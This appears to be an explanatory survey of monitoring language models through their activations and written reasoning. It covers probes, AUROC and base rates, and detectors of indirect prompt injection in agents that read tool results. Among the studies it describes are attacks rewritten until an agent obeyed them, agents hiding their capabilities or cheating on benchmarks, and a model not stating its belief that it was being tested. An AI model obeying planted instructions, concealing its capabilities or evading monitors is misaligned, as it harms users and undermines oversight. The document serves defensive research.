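# Monitoring what a language model is doing from its activations and its written reasoning

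## What is there to read inside a language model, and how is a reading scored?

Monitoring a language model means checking, while it works, what task it is doing and how it reaches its answer. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating that prediction. A monitor can read the text: the user's request, the model's reply and, in many current models, the written reasoning that comes before the reply. It can also use the numbers the model computes to produce each word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these numbers as rich in information but opaque to a human reader. A monitor that uses them therefore needs a tool to turn them into a verdict. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier.

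### From prompt to answer

The software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from the model's fixed vocabulary. The prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" might become the six tokens "Is", "91", "a", "prime", "number" and "?". Each token is then assigned a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, that encodes the token's identity and, in some designs, its position. This list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, which every later stage of the model reads and adds to.

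The lists then go through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token's stream from the streams of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's stream separately. Neither part overwrites what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as a plain sum:

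h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is a token's residual stream after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. An activation is the value of h(ℓ): the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Since attention only looks backwards, the stream for "91" never holds anything about the word "prime", which comes later. The stream for the question mark can draw on the whole prompt.

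Monitors usually read the residual stream because, in a standard model, it is the only channel that carries information across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. If an early layer computes something about 91 that a later layer needs, the result has to pass through the residual stream. It may still be hard to find there, and it may be easier to find at some layers than at others. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports evidence, from six composite tasks and four models, that a model handles different parts of one task at different layers.

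After the last layer, the model converts the final list at the question mark into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose "No" gets 0.6 and "Yes" gets 0.3. The software picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "No", the transcript doesn't show that "Yes" had a probability of 0.3.

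Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Here the trace might begin "91 is 7 times 13". The model produces the trace in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. Each token goes back in as input, so later steps can build on "7 times 13" once it is written down.

A text monitor is a second language model that judges the first from its transcript. The transcript includes the prompt, the answer, any actions such as commands or searches, and the reasoning trace if the developer makes it available. It doesn't include the model's activations. Llama-3.3-70B would compute 480 of these for a six-token prompt alone, one for each token at each of its 80 layers. An activation monitor can work without the text. It reads some of the activations, often from a single layer, for the prompt and then for each token of the trace and the answer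 as the model writes them.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that text monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperform monitors that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring this reasoning but acknowledges that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not keep working. OpenAI has since acknowledged a decrease in how well monitors can track its GPT-6 Astra model through its reasoning, and the post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company as looking into activation monitoring among the alternatives. Activations might reveal beliefs that a model does not state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal state suggested that it believed the situation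 was a test, although it had not said so.

### Linear probes

Researchers train a probe to predict some property of the model or the text from activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching number. The constant b shifts that sum up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probe's estimate of the probability that the property is present. The monitor raises an alarm when p passes a chosen threshold.

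Suppose activations have three numbers instead of several thousand, and the property is "this prompt calls for arithmetic". The question about 91 gives h = (1.2, −0.4, 0.6), and a request for a poem gives h = (0.2, 0.9, 1.0). The trained probe has weights w = (1.5, −2.0, −0.5) and b = 0.1. For the question about 91, the sum is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4, and σ(2.4) is about 0.92. For the poem, it is 0.3 − 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −1.9, and σ(−1.9) is about 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both prompts correctly.

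Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b to minimize a penalty, the cross-entropy, over the whole set, and leaves the language model unchanged. An example with the property adds −ln p to the penalty, and an example without it adds −ln(1 − p), so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one. If all the weights start at zero, the toy probe gives both prompts 0.5. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, then adds half of the arithmetic activation to the weights and subtracts half of the poem activation, which makes w = (0.5, −0.65, −0.2) and leaves b at zero. The probe now gives the arithmetic prompt 0.68 and the poem 0.34. Further steps over many examples widen the gap.

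A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, and a probe's designer has to decide how to combine them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and a probe that flags conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. A probe that read only the last token did consistently badly, even though that token can in principle draw on everything before it. Probes that pooled all the tokens did best, including the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

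The labels matter as much as the formula, because the probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write and label their training conversations. Their first attempts relied on particular words to convey the stakes, so they generated the data in stages and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial". Bad behaviour may also be too rare to supply many examples. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones works better on average than keeping the two groups equal in size.

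The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a system. In a 50-layer network, predictions of what a picture showed improved almost steadily with depth. Deeper layers cannot hold more information about the picture, since each layer can only rework what the layer below passes up. Alain and Bengio attributed the improvement to the network gradually putting the information into a form that a linear classifier can pick out. The same holds for text. An activation contains no information about the prompt that isn't already in the prompt, but it does depend on how the particular model has processed the prompt.

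### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses that information to produce its answer. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to the experimental setup, in which researchers train the probe separately from the model and score it without reference to the model's own output.

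This gap occurs in practice. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. The random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%, even though the network itself could not yet recognise digits. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training set. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, which retrains the probe on randomly labelled examples and measures how much of its accuracy remains. Linear probes tended to lose much more accuracy than complex ones, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

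Three further experiments in Belinkov's review bear directly on use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that the property was of no help with the task, and found that probes could still predict it from the models' activations. Elazar and colleagues went the other way and removed a property from the activations, by finding the directions that linear probes relied on and erasing them. Properties that probes read very well sometimes turned out to matter little, in that the model predicted words about as well without them. Against this, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations in the direction a probe indicated for whether a verb should be singular or plural, and their model then did better on sentences that test exactly that. So some probes do find what a model uses, but it takes an intervention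 to tell which, and a probe's accuracy alone cannot settle it. (Later work adds a direction to the activations and watches whether behaviour changes as predicted.)

A signal that reliably accompanies an attack can be useful to a monitor even when the model ignores it. Problems arise when people take the reading as an account of what the model is doing, or when the signal and the behaviour stop occurring together. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so to some extent they were picking up alarming vocabulary.

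### What a monitor may claim to read

Claims about monitors cover at least four things, all of which the prompt about 91 can illustrate. One is the task or instructions the model is following. Suppose the user pastes in a web page along with the question, and the page contains the line "write a poem instead". The claim might be that a monitor can tell whether the model is still answering the question or has switched to the poem. Labels are easy to produce because the experimenter writes the prompts. The risk is that a probe detects the stray instruction on the page whether or not the model follows it, which is again the problem of distinguishing information that is present from information the model uses.

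Another target is how the model reaches its answer. Asked whether 91 is prime, the model may recall the factors from training or try out divisors. It replies "No" in both cases, so experimenters can't use the reply to label which method it used. They have to find questions for which only one method is plausible, such as a famous fact for recall and a made-up calculation for working out the answer. They then have to make sure that the probe is not responding to some other difference between the two sets of questions.

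Another possible claim is that a monitor can read the answer a model has reached before the model writes it. This claim is the easiest to check, because the answer soon appears in the text. The reading does not show how the model reached that answer.

Finally, a monitor can look for behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the user adds "I'm fairly sure it is prime" and the model agrees, the cause could be sycophancy or bad arithmetic. A sound label requires a comparison with the model's answer when the user offers no opinion. Correctly reading "Yes" as the model's settled answer doesn't show which explanation is right.

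Some of the best-developed probes support a more modest claim than any of these. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026), and McKenzie and colleagues built one to recognise high-stakes conversations. Both classify the text that goes into the model, so their success is weaker evidence about what the model is doing with that text.

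### AUROC and rare behaviour

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one. Suppose three sycophantic replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four ordinary replies score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each sycophantic reply with each ordinary one gives twelve pairs. The sycophantic reply scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

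The AUROC does not depend on how common bad cases are, because it always compares one positive with one negative. But when bad cases are rare, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 interactions are bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
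|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, about one in 112. On a test set of 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless cases, the same monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. Its AUROC would also look excellent, at 0.945 if straight lines join its one operating point to the two ends of the curve. For half of its alarms in the larger population to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless interactions.

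The same base-rate problem has misled people in other fields. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes a program that picks out web pages in a rare language. With 99% precision and 99% recall on balanced data, the program might find 9,900 of 10,000 genuine pages. But across 100 billion documents, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would add 10 million wrong ones.

A 90% catch rate with a 1% false-positive rate is generous to present monitors. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In the million interactions above, where targets are much rarer, the probe's rates would give 43 true alarms among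 some 10,000. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes that detect mistakes when a model calls outside software, with the catch rate fixed at 90%. The probes wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls on average in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. At 34%, the million interactions would produce roughly 340,000 false alarms.

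The same arithmetic applies to text monitors. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had recent language models review logs of AI agents. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the cheating on benchmark tasks and around 80% of the cases in which an agent hid what it could do. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough for uses that require catching nearly every instance.

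The AUROC also leaves out the choice of threshold, which anyone deploying a monitor has to make. A threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found for its probes. When Kramár and colleagues set their threshold, they accounted for the rarity of attacks by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack less than a miss, because they could accept flagging such questions occasionally.

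How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. 9,999 of them would be unacceptable if each blocked a user, but they mostly just add computation if each sends the conversation to a slower, more careful monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system, which has activation probes as its bottom layer and a model-based reviewer as the next. Suppose the second monitor also catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, and that its mistakes are independent of the first's. Of the 10,089 flagged interactions, it would keep 81 bad ones and about 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

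That depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 comparison, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, but Kramár and colleagues' figures for Gemini give some reason to doubt this. Their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, doing the same job as a text monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14% of the security questions. Both monitors had more false alarms on the same kind of prompt, which is also the kind a probe is most likely to pass to the second stage.

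## Can activations show that a model has taken on a task its user did not set?

An assistant that searches the web or sorts email reads text that its user did not write, and that text may contain instructions, like the line "write a poem instead" in the earlier example. Attackers can plant such instructions to make an assistant leak data or take actions its user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An activation monitor can catch it only if the task a model is working on affects the model's activations. Two papers from 2023 showed that it does, at least for simple tasks.

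### Task vectors and function vectors

Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow". "Corn →" alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be a colour, so that information has to reach the final arrow from the earlier examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single activation could carry this information. They ran a model on some examples followed by a dummy word and an arrow, and copied the final arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then gave the model a new word and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples. Without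 the copy, they reached only 10% to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues called the copied activation a task vector. It could override the prompt. When the examples in the prompt turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Vectors from different examples of the same task also clustered together, which would let a classifier tell tasks apart.

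Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. Each layer has several of these heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed a consistent rule. They then replaced the heads' outputs one by one with each head's average output on intact examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A few heads had most of the effect. For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they added together the average outputs of the top ten and called the sum a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream in prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, which needed 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

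In both experiments, changing the activations changed the model's behaviour, which shows that the model uses this information. But the tasks were tiny, and the prompts set them by example, whereas users and attackers mostly write instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well, and in the best models these raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples relied on mostly different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only four to seven were the same, depending on the model. Davidson and colleagues think this will make it hard to build one monitor that recognises a task however the prompt presents it.

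### How TaskTracker works

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, avoided this problem by detecting task drift without identifying the task. Task drift occurs when a model departs from its user's task because of instructions in outside text. Their system, TaskTracker, looks for signs of drift in how the model's activations shift when it reads that text. Even harmless instructions count, because they think text that an application supplies as data should never act as a command.

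Suppose a user asks a question about a passage from Wikipedia. TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request alone and records the activation at the last token. It then runs the model on the request and the passage together, and again records the activation at the last token. Both times, a template around the input asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list. The template is there to make the last token's activation depend more heavily on whatever instructions the model has received. Subtracting one reading from the other gives the activation delta:

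Δ = h(request + passage) − h(request)

The subtraction matters because users can ask for anything, and the starting activation depends on the request. Suppose one number in the activation rises by 1.2 whenever a passage contains an instruction. For a simple question, the number starts at 0.5, and a passage with an inserted instruction raises it to 1.7. For a translation request, it starts at 1.8, and a clean passage leaves it there. The final values alone make the clean passage look slightly more suspicious, but the deltas, 1.2 and 0, correctly rank the passage with the inserted instruction higher.

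Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two classifiers. One is an ordinary linear probe, which takes the delta from a single layer. The other is a small neural network that converts the activations from several layers into a list of 1,024 numbers, and is trained on triplets: a request alone, the same request with a clean passage, and a request with a passage that contains an inserted instruction. For each triplet, the training penalty is

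max(0, d(request, clean) − d(request, inserted) + 0.3)

where d is the squared distance between two of the network's outputs. If the clean passage is at a distance of 0.2 and the passage with the instruction is at 0.4, the penalty is 0.1. It reaches zero once the second distance grows to 0.5. In use, the system raises an alarm when the distance between the request alone and the request with its passage exceeds a threshold.

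The distance can also help to find the instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues recomputed it as Mixtral 8x7B, one of their six models, read further into each passage. Averaged over 2,300 passages, the distance began to rise where the inserted instruction started and kept growing as the model read more of it. In a clean passage it moved up and down within a lower range. (Working out what the instruction says takes other methods, which turn activations into words.)

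### What the tests found

The TaskTracker dataset has more than 500,000 examples. The instructions inserted during training were all harmless, such as trivia questions and everyday writing tasks, and appeared at the start, middle or end of a passage. The test set used programming tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Inserting an instruction makes a passage longer, so a probe could learn simply to flag long inputs. To guard against this, Abdelnabi and colleagues took the clean test passages from a dataset whose texts typically run to several paragraphs, which such a probe would wrongly flag.

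The linear probes did very well on this test. The table gives their AUROC at the first layer and at the best and deepest of the layers tested.

| Model | Layer 0 | Best layer tested | Deepest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
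| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.933 |

All six models date from 2023 or 2024. Layer 0 gave weak results in all of them, which suggests that the signal depends on later processing. In Llama-3 70B the signal also weakened from 0.994 at layer 31 to 0.933 at layer 79, so a developer can't simply read the last layer. The triplet network is more complex than the linear probe but did no better. Its best results ranged from 0.983 to 0.994, and on Llama-3 70B it fell as low as 0.833 when it used layers 32 to 47. The template was unnecessary, at least on Mistral 7B, where a linear probe reached 0.999 without it.

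A probe could get high scores like these by detecting the change of subject when a trivia question appears in a passage about something else. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore tried inserting questions about the passage itself, and their probe for Phi-3 3.8B still detected them. They then made the clean passages harder to distinguish by including the same questions as a natural part of the text. Where the passage with an insertion asked the model to name the capital of France, the clean one said that the reader might be wondering what the capital of France was, and gave the answer.

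In this check, the early layers did not do much better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7. The AUROC rose to 0.989 at layer 15 and 0.997 at layer 23, so the later layers must reflect more than the topic or the presence of a question. But the check can't rule out that they reflect the phrasing of requests, since all the insertions opened with a similar "please answer" formula and the clean passages did not. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the activations capture, and that it could be something structural about where instructions sit in the text.

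They also ran the Phi-3 14B probe on a private collection of about 13,000 examples, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, computer code and much subtler instructions. The AUROC dropped to 0.934. Retraining the probe on similar data recovered most of the loss, raising the AUROC to 0.989. A commercial text classifier already trained on such data scored 0.959. Even a near-perfect score may not show that a probe detects what it is meant to detect. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied an agent that reads screenshots and could not rule out that their probe was detecting the presence of a banner, whatever the banner said.

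### Perceiving an instruction and obeying it

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested whether TaskTracker's signal depends on the model obeying the inserted instruction. They had GPT-4 sort the models' answers by whether the model had carried out the inserted task, refused it, or not reacted to it. The average distances were about the same in all three groups. TaskTracker's alarm therefore indicates that the model has registered an instruction in the outside text, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will follow it.

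If a model reads an inserted instruction, disregards it and answers the user's question, TaskTracker is likely to raise an alarm even though the model has stayed on its task. Abdelnabi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because predicting whether an attack will work is hard, and a developer who wants no instructions at all in outside text doesn't need to predict it. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the model is doing.

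But another of their experiments suggests that the signal does more than detect imperative sentences. They asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which are full of instructions meant for another chatbot. With a plain request for a summary, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean passages and 1.57 for passages with inserted instructions. The distance fell to 1.03 when the request marked off the conversation and told the model not to follow any instructions in it. A longer, more emphatic warning reduced it to 0.54, about the same as for clean passages. The conversations were the same each time, so the change must come from how the model processed them in light of the warning.

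Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that activations reflect the instructions a model is likely to execute. That is hard to reconcile with the similar distances for obeyed and refused tasks. Both results could be explained if the signal tracks whether the model treats a piece of text as a request addressed to it. The warning would change how the model treats the text, but a model that refuses a harmful request has still processed it as a request, and the test set contained many harmful requests. This remains a conjecture, because the summarising experiment measured distances and not whether Mixtral obeyed less often.

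Something similar happens with tasks that nobody has tampered with. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with examples of one of 14 simple tasks. Linear probes could identify the task from tokens all through the prompt. They also copied activations into prompts without examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done, to see which ones would make the model perform the task. Few did, and those came mainly from the colon just before the answer. Li and colleagues describe the widespread information as inert and distinguish it from an active form that appears when the model needs it. A probe can therefore identify a task from a token's activation even when copying that activation would not make the model perform the task.

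### Agents that read tool results

TaskTracker's tests used one request and one passage at a time. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as an email search, reads the result and decides what to do next, and any of these results can contain an inserted instruction. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this setting in eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, to Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion. The agents did banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing this kind of attack.

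Dong and colleagues use a simpler method than TaskTracker's, with no subtraction and no template. A linear probe reads one activation just before the model starts writing and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an inserted instruction. They call the presence of such an instruction exposure, and they label it the same way whether or not the agent then obeys it.

Dong and colleagues trained each probe on eight combinations of environment, system prompt and insertion style, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer in each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979, against 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions in the activations. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best layer using the same test data. The best layer also varied widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 92 of 93 in Kimi-K3. A developer would have to search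 for the right layer in each new model, using data separate from the test set.

The probe for Qwen3-8B also worked outside AgentDojo. It scored 0.965 without further training on about 15,000 decision points from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. Dong and colleagues also built a Chinese copy of AgentDojo. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on the Chinese version, compared with 0.976 for one trained in Chinese. A probe trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version, compared with 0.975 for one trained in English. A probe that had only memorised particular English phrases could not have done this. Still, most of the evidence comes from one benchmark with six styles of insertion, and none of the attacks in the study used text directly optimised to fool the probe.

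Dong and colleagues also ran transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's probe. It detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe did. This helps developers who can't access the activations of the model they use. It also means that the probe mostly detects a property of the transcript that any capable reader could recognise, rather than something specific to the agent that wrote it.

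It is harder to predict from activations whether the agent will obey an inserted instruction than to detect that it has just read one. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues trained probes on different labels and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar data. Probes for exposure scored 0.959 to 0.976, while probes for whether the attack would eventually succeed scored 0.825 to 0.891. Some of this gap is expected, since the outcome can depend on steps the agent has not yet taken. Probes for whether an inserted instruction had appeared anywhere earlier in the conversation scored 0.874 to 0.932, so the signal is clearest just after the model has read the instruction.

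Qwen3-8B often obeyed inserted instructions even when the exposure signal was strong. Dong and colleagues collected 500 successful attacks by having another model rewrite the instructions until Qwen3-8B followed them. The original probe separated exposed from unexposed steps in these runs with an AUROC of 0.999. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to assess the agent's reasoning and next action in 634 steps that the probe had correctly flagged, taken from some of the hardest attacks. In 47.0% of these steps, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not respond to it effectively. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In the remaining 22.1%, it recognised the risk and acted safely.

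Attacks often failed even when the agent never discussed the danger. When the agent recognised the risk and acted safely at a step, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but such steps made up less than half of the steps in runs where the attack failed.

Even so, a signal of exposure can be enough to act on. When the probe detected exposure, Dong and colleagues inserted a short reminder at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it not to carry out tasks that came from tool results. On a set of difficult attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Giving the reminder at every step cut it to 3.6%, but the agent then completed only 54.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69.1% when the reminder depended on the probe. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the inserted task was not the user's,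 but carried it out in its next action.

Dong and colleagues also tried to find out what the probes respond to. At the start of each model's reasoning, they presented 128 possible descriptions of the situation as a forced choice, and compared the probabilities the model gave with the probe's scores. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was never the best match. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. For Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, three of the models that attacks rarely fooled, the best match concerned whether inserted instructions were influencing the model's planned response. This fits the idea that these models connect the signal to their next action, but a pattern across eight models is weak evidence.

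### Which signals follow obedience?

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five internal signals on successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Of these, 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Each figure in the table is the AUROC for distinguishing either the successful or the failed attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

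| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe for inserted instructions (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Words the activations point towards (J-lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Loss of attention to the user's instruction (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Resemblance of outside text to a system message (role probe) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
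| Exposure probe from Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield, the method closest to an ordinary linear probe, was better at catching attacks that failed than attacks that worked. On Qwen, it scored 0.898 on the failed attacks and only 0.637 on the successful ones, which a user most needs to know about. Attention Tracker, which measures how far certain attention heads turn away from the user's instruction at the end of the prompt, was better at catching the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey point out that a model can only follow an inserted instruction by drawing on that part of the text, so measuring where attention goes gets closer to what makes the model obey than measuring what the prompt contains.

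The training labels do not fully determine which pattern a method follows. Dong and colleagues' probe was trained to detect exposure whether or not the attack succeeded, yet in Gupta and Tembey's tests it did better on the attacks that worked. Its overall scores, 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, were also much lower than in the original study. Gupta and Tembey had adapted all five methods to a common prompt format, so their results are weak evidence of how well each would perform in its intended setting.

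The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording. A blatant attack may be easy for a probe to detect and easy for a model to ignore, in which case PIShield would detect failed attacks more readily even if its signal were unrelated to whether the model follows the attack. Gupta and Tembey made a difference in wording more likely by replacing 53 failed attacks for Qwen and 234 for Gemma with rewritten versions that succeeded. A cleaner test would run the same prompt many times and compare the runs in which the model followed the attack with those in which it did not. That would work only for signals that develop after the model starts writing, because until then the activations are the same in every run.

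*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) comes closest to predicting whether a model will obey inserted instructions. It uses a probe to estimate how strongly the model represents a piece of text as coming from its user. Over 1,000 trials, agents obeyed inserted instructions 2% of the time when this estimate was in its lowest range and 70% of the time when it was in its highest.

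## Can activations be turned into a written account of what the model is doing?

Dong and colleagues' probe can detect that a tool result contains an inserted instruction, but not what the instruction is. Anyone reviewing the alarm would want to know whether the instruction concerns a meeting time or a bank transfer. Building a separate probe for every possible instruction isn't practical, because each probe needs labelled examples of an instruction someone has already thought of.

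Ordinary requests also contain several instructions. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an email to a boss that is polite, mentions the date of a meeting and doesn't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party. A single score can't show which of these four instructions the model has registered, but a written list could. Researchers have therefore built activation verbalisers, language models trained to take in another model's activations and describe them in words.

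### Asking questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer written questions about activations. They put an instruction, such as "act like a pirate", in front of ordinary prompts and had a GPT model write questions and answers about it. One question might be what tone the assistant will take. They then ran the target model on the combined prompt, inserted its activations into a copy of the model, and trained the copy to answer the questions correctly. The copy isn't given the instruction as text, so it has to get the answer from the activations.

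Earlier methods, such as Patchscopes, inserted activations into a model that had not been trained to read them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, credits LatentQA with addressing this problem, but lists generalisation of the learned translation as a remaining difficulty.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve generalisation with more varied training data. They used about a million examples of three kinds: Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review is positive), and tasks in which the model predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it has received. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make examples from any text.

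A prompt to an activation oracle gives the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question. At each placeholder, the software adds one of the target model's activations to the oracle's own:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the software divides v by 25 before adding it. This scaling lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

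Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without using it. The word did not appear in the prompt. The oracle had not been trained on such models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method of reading activations. In another test, the target model followed hidden instructions that it had to decode from its prompt, and the oracle's advantage was smaller, at 59% to 52%.

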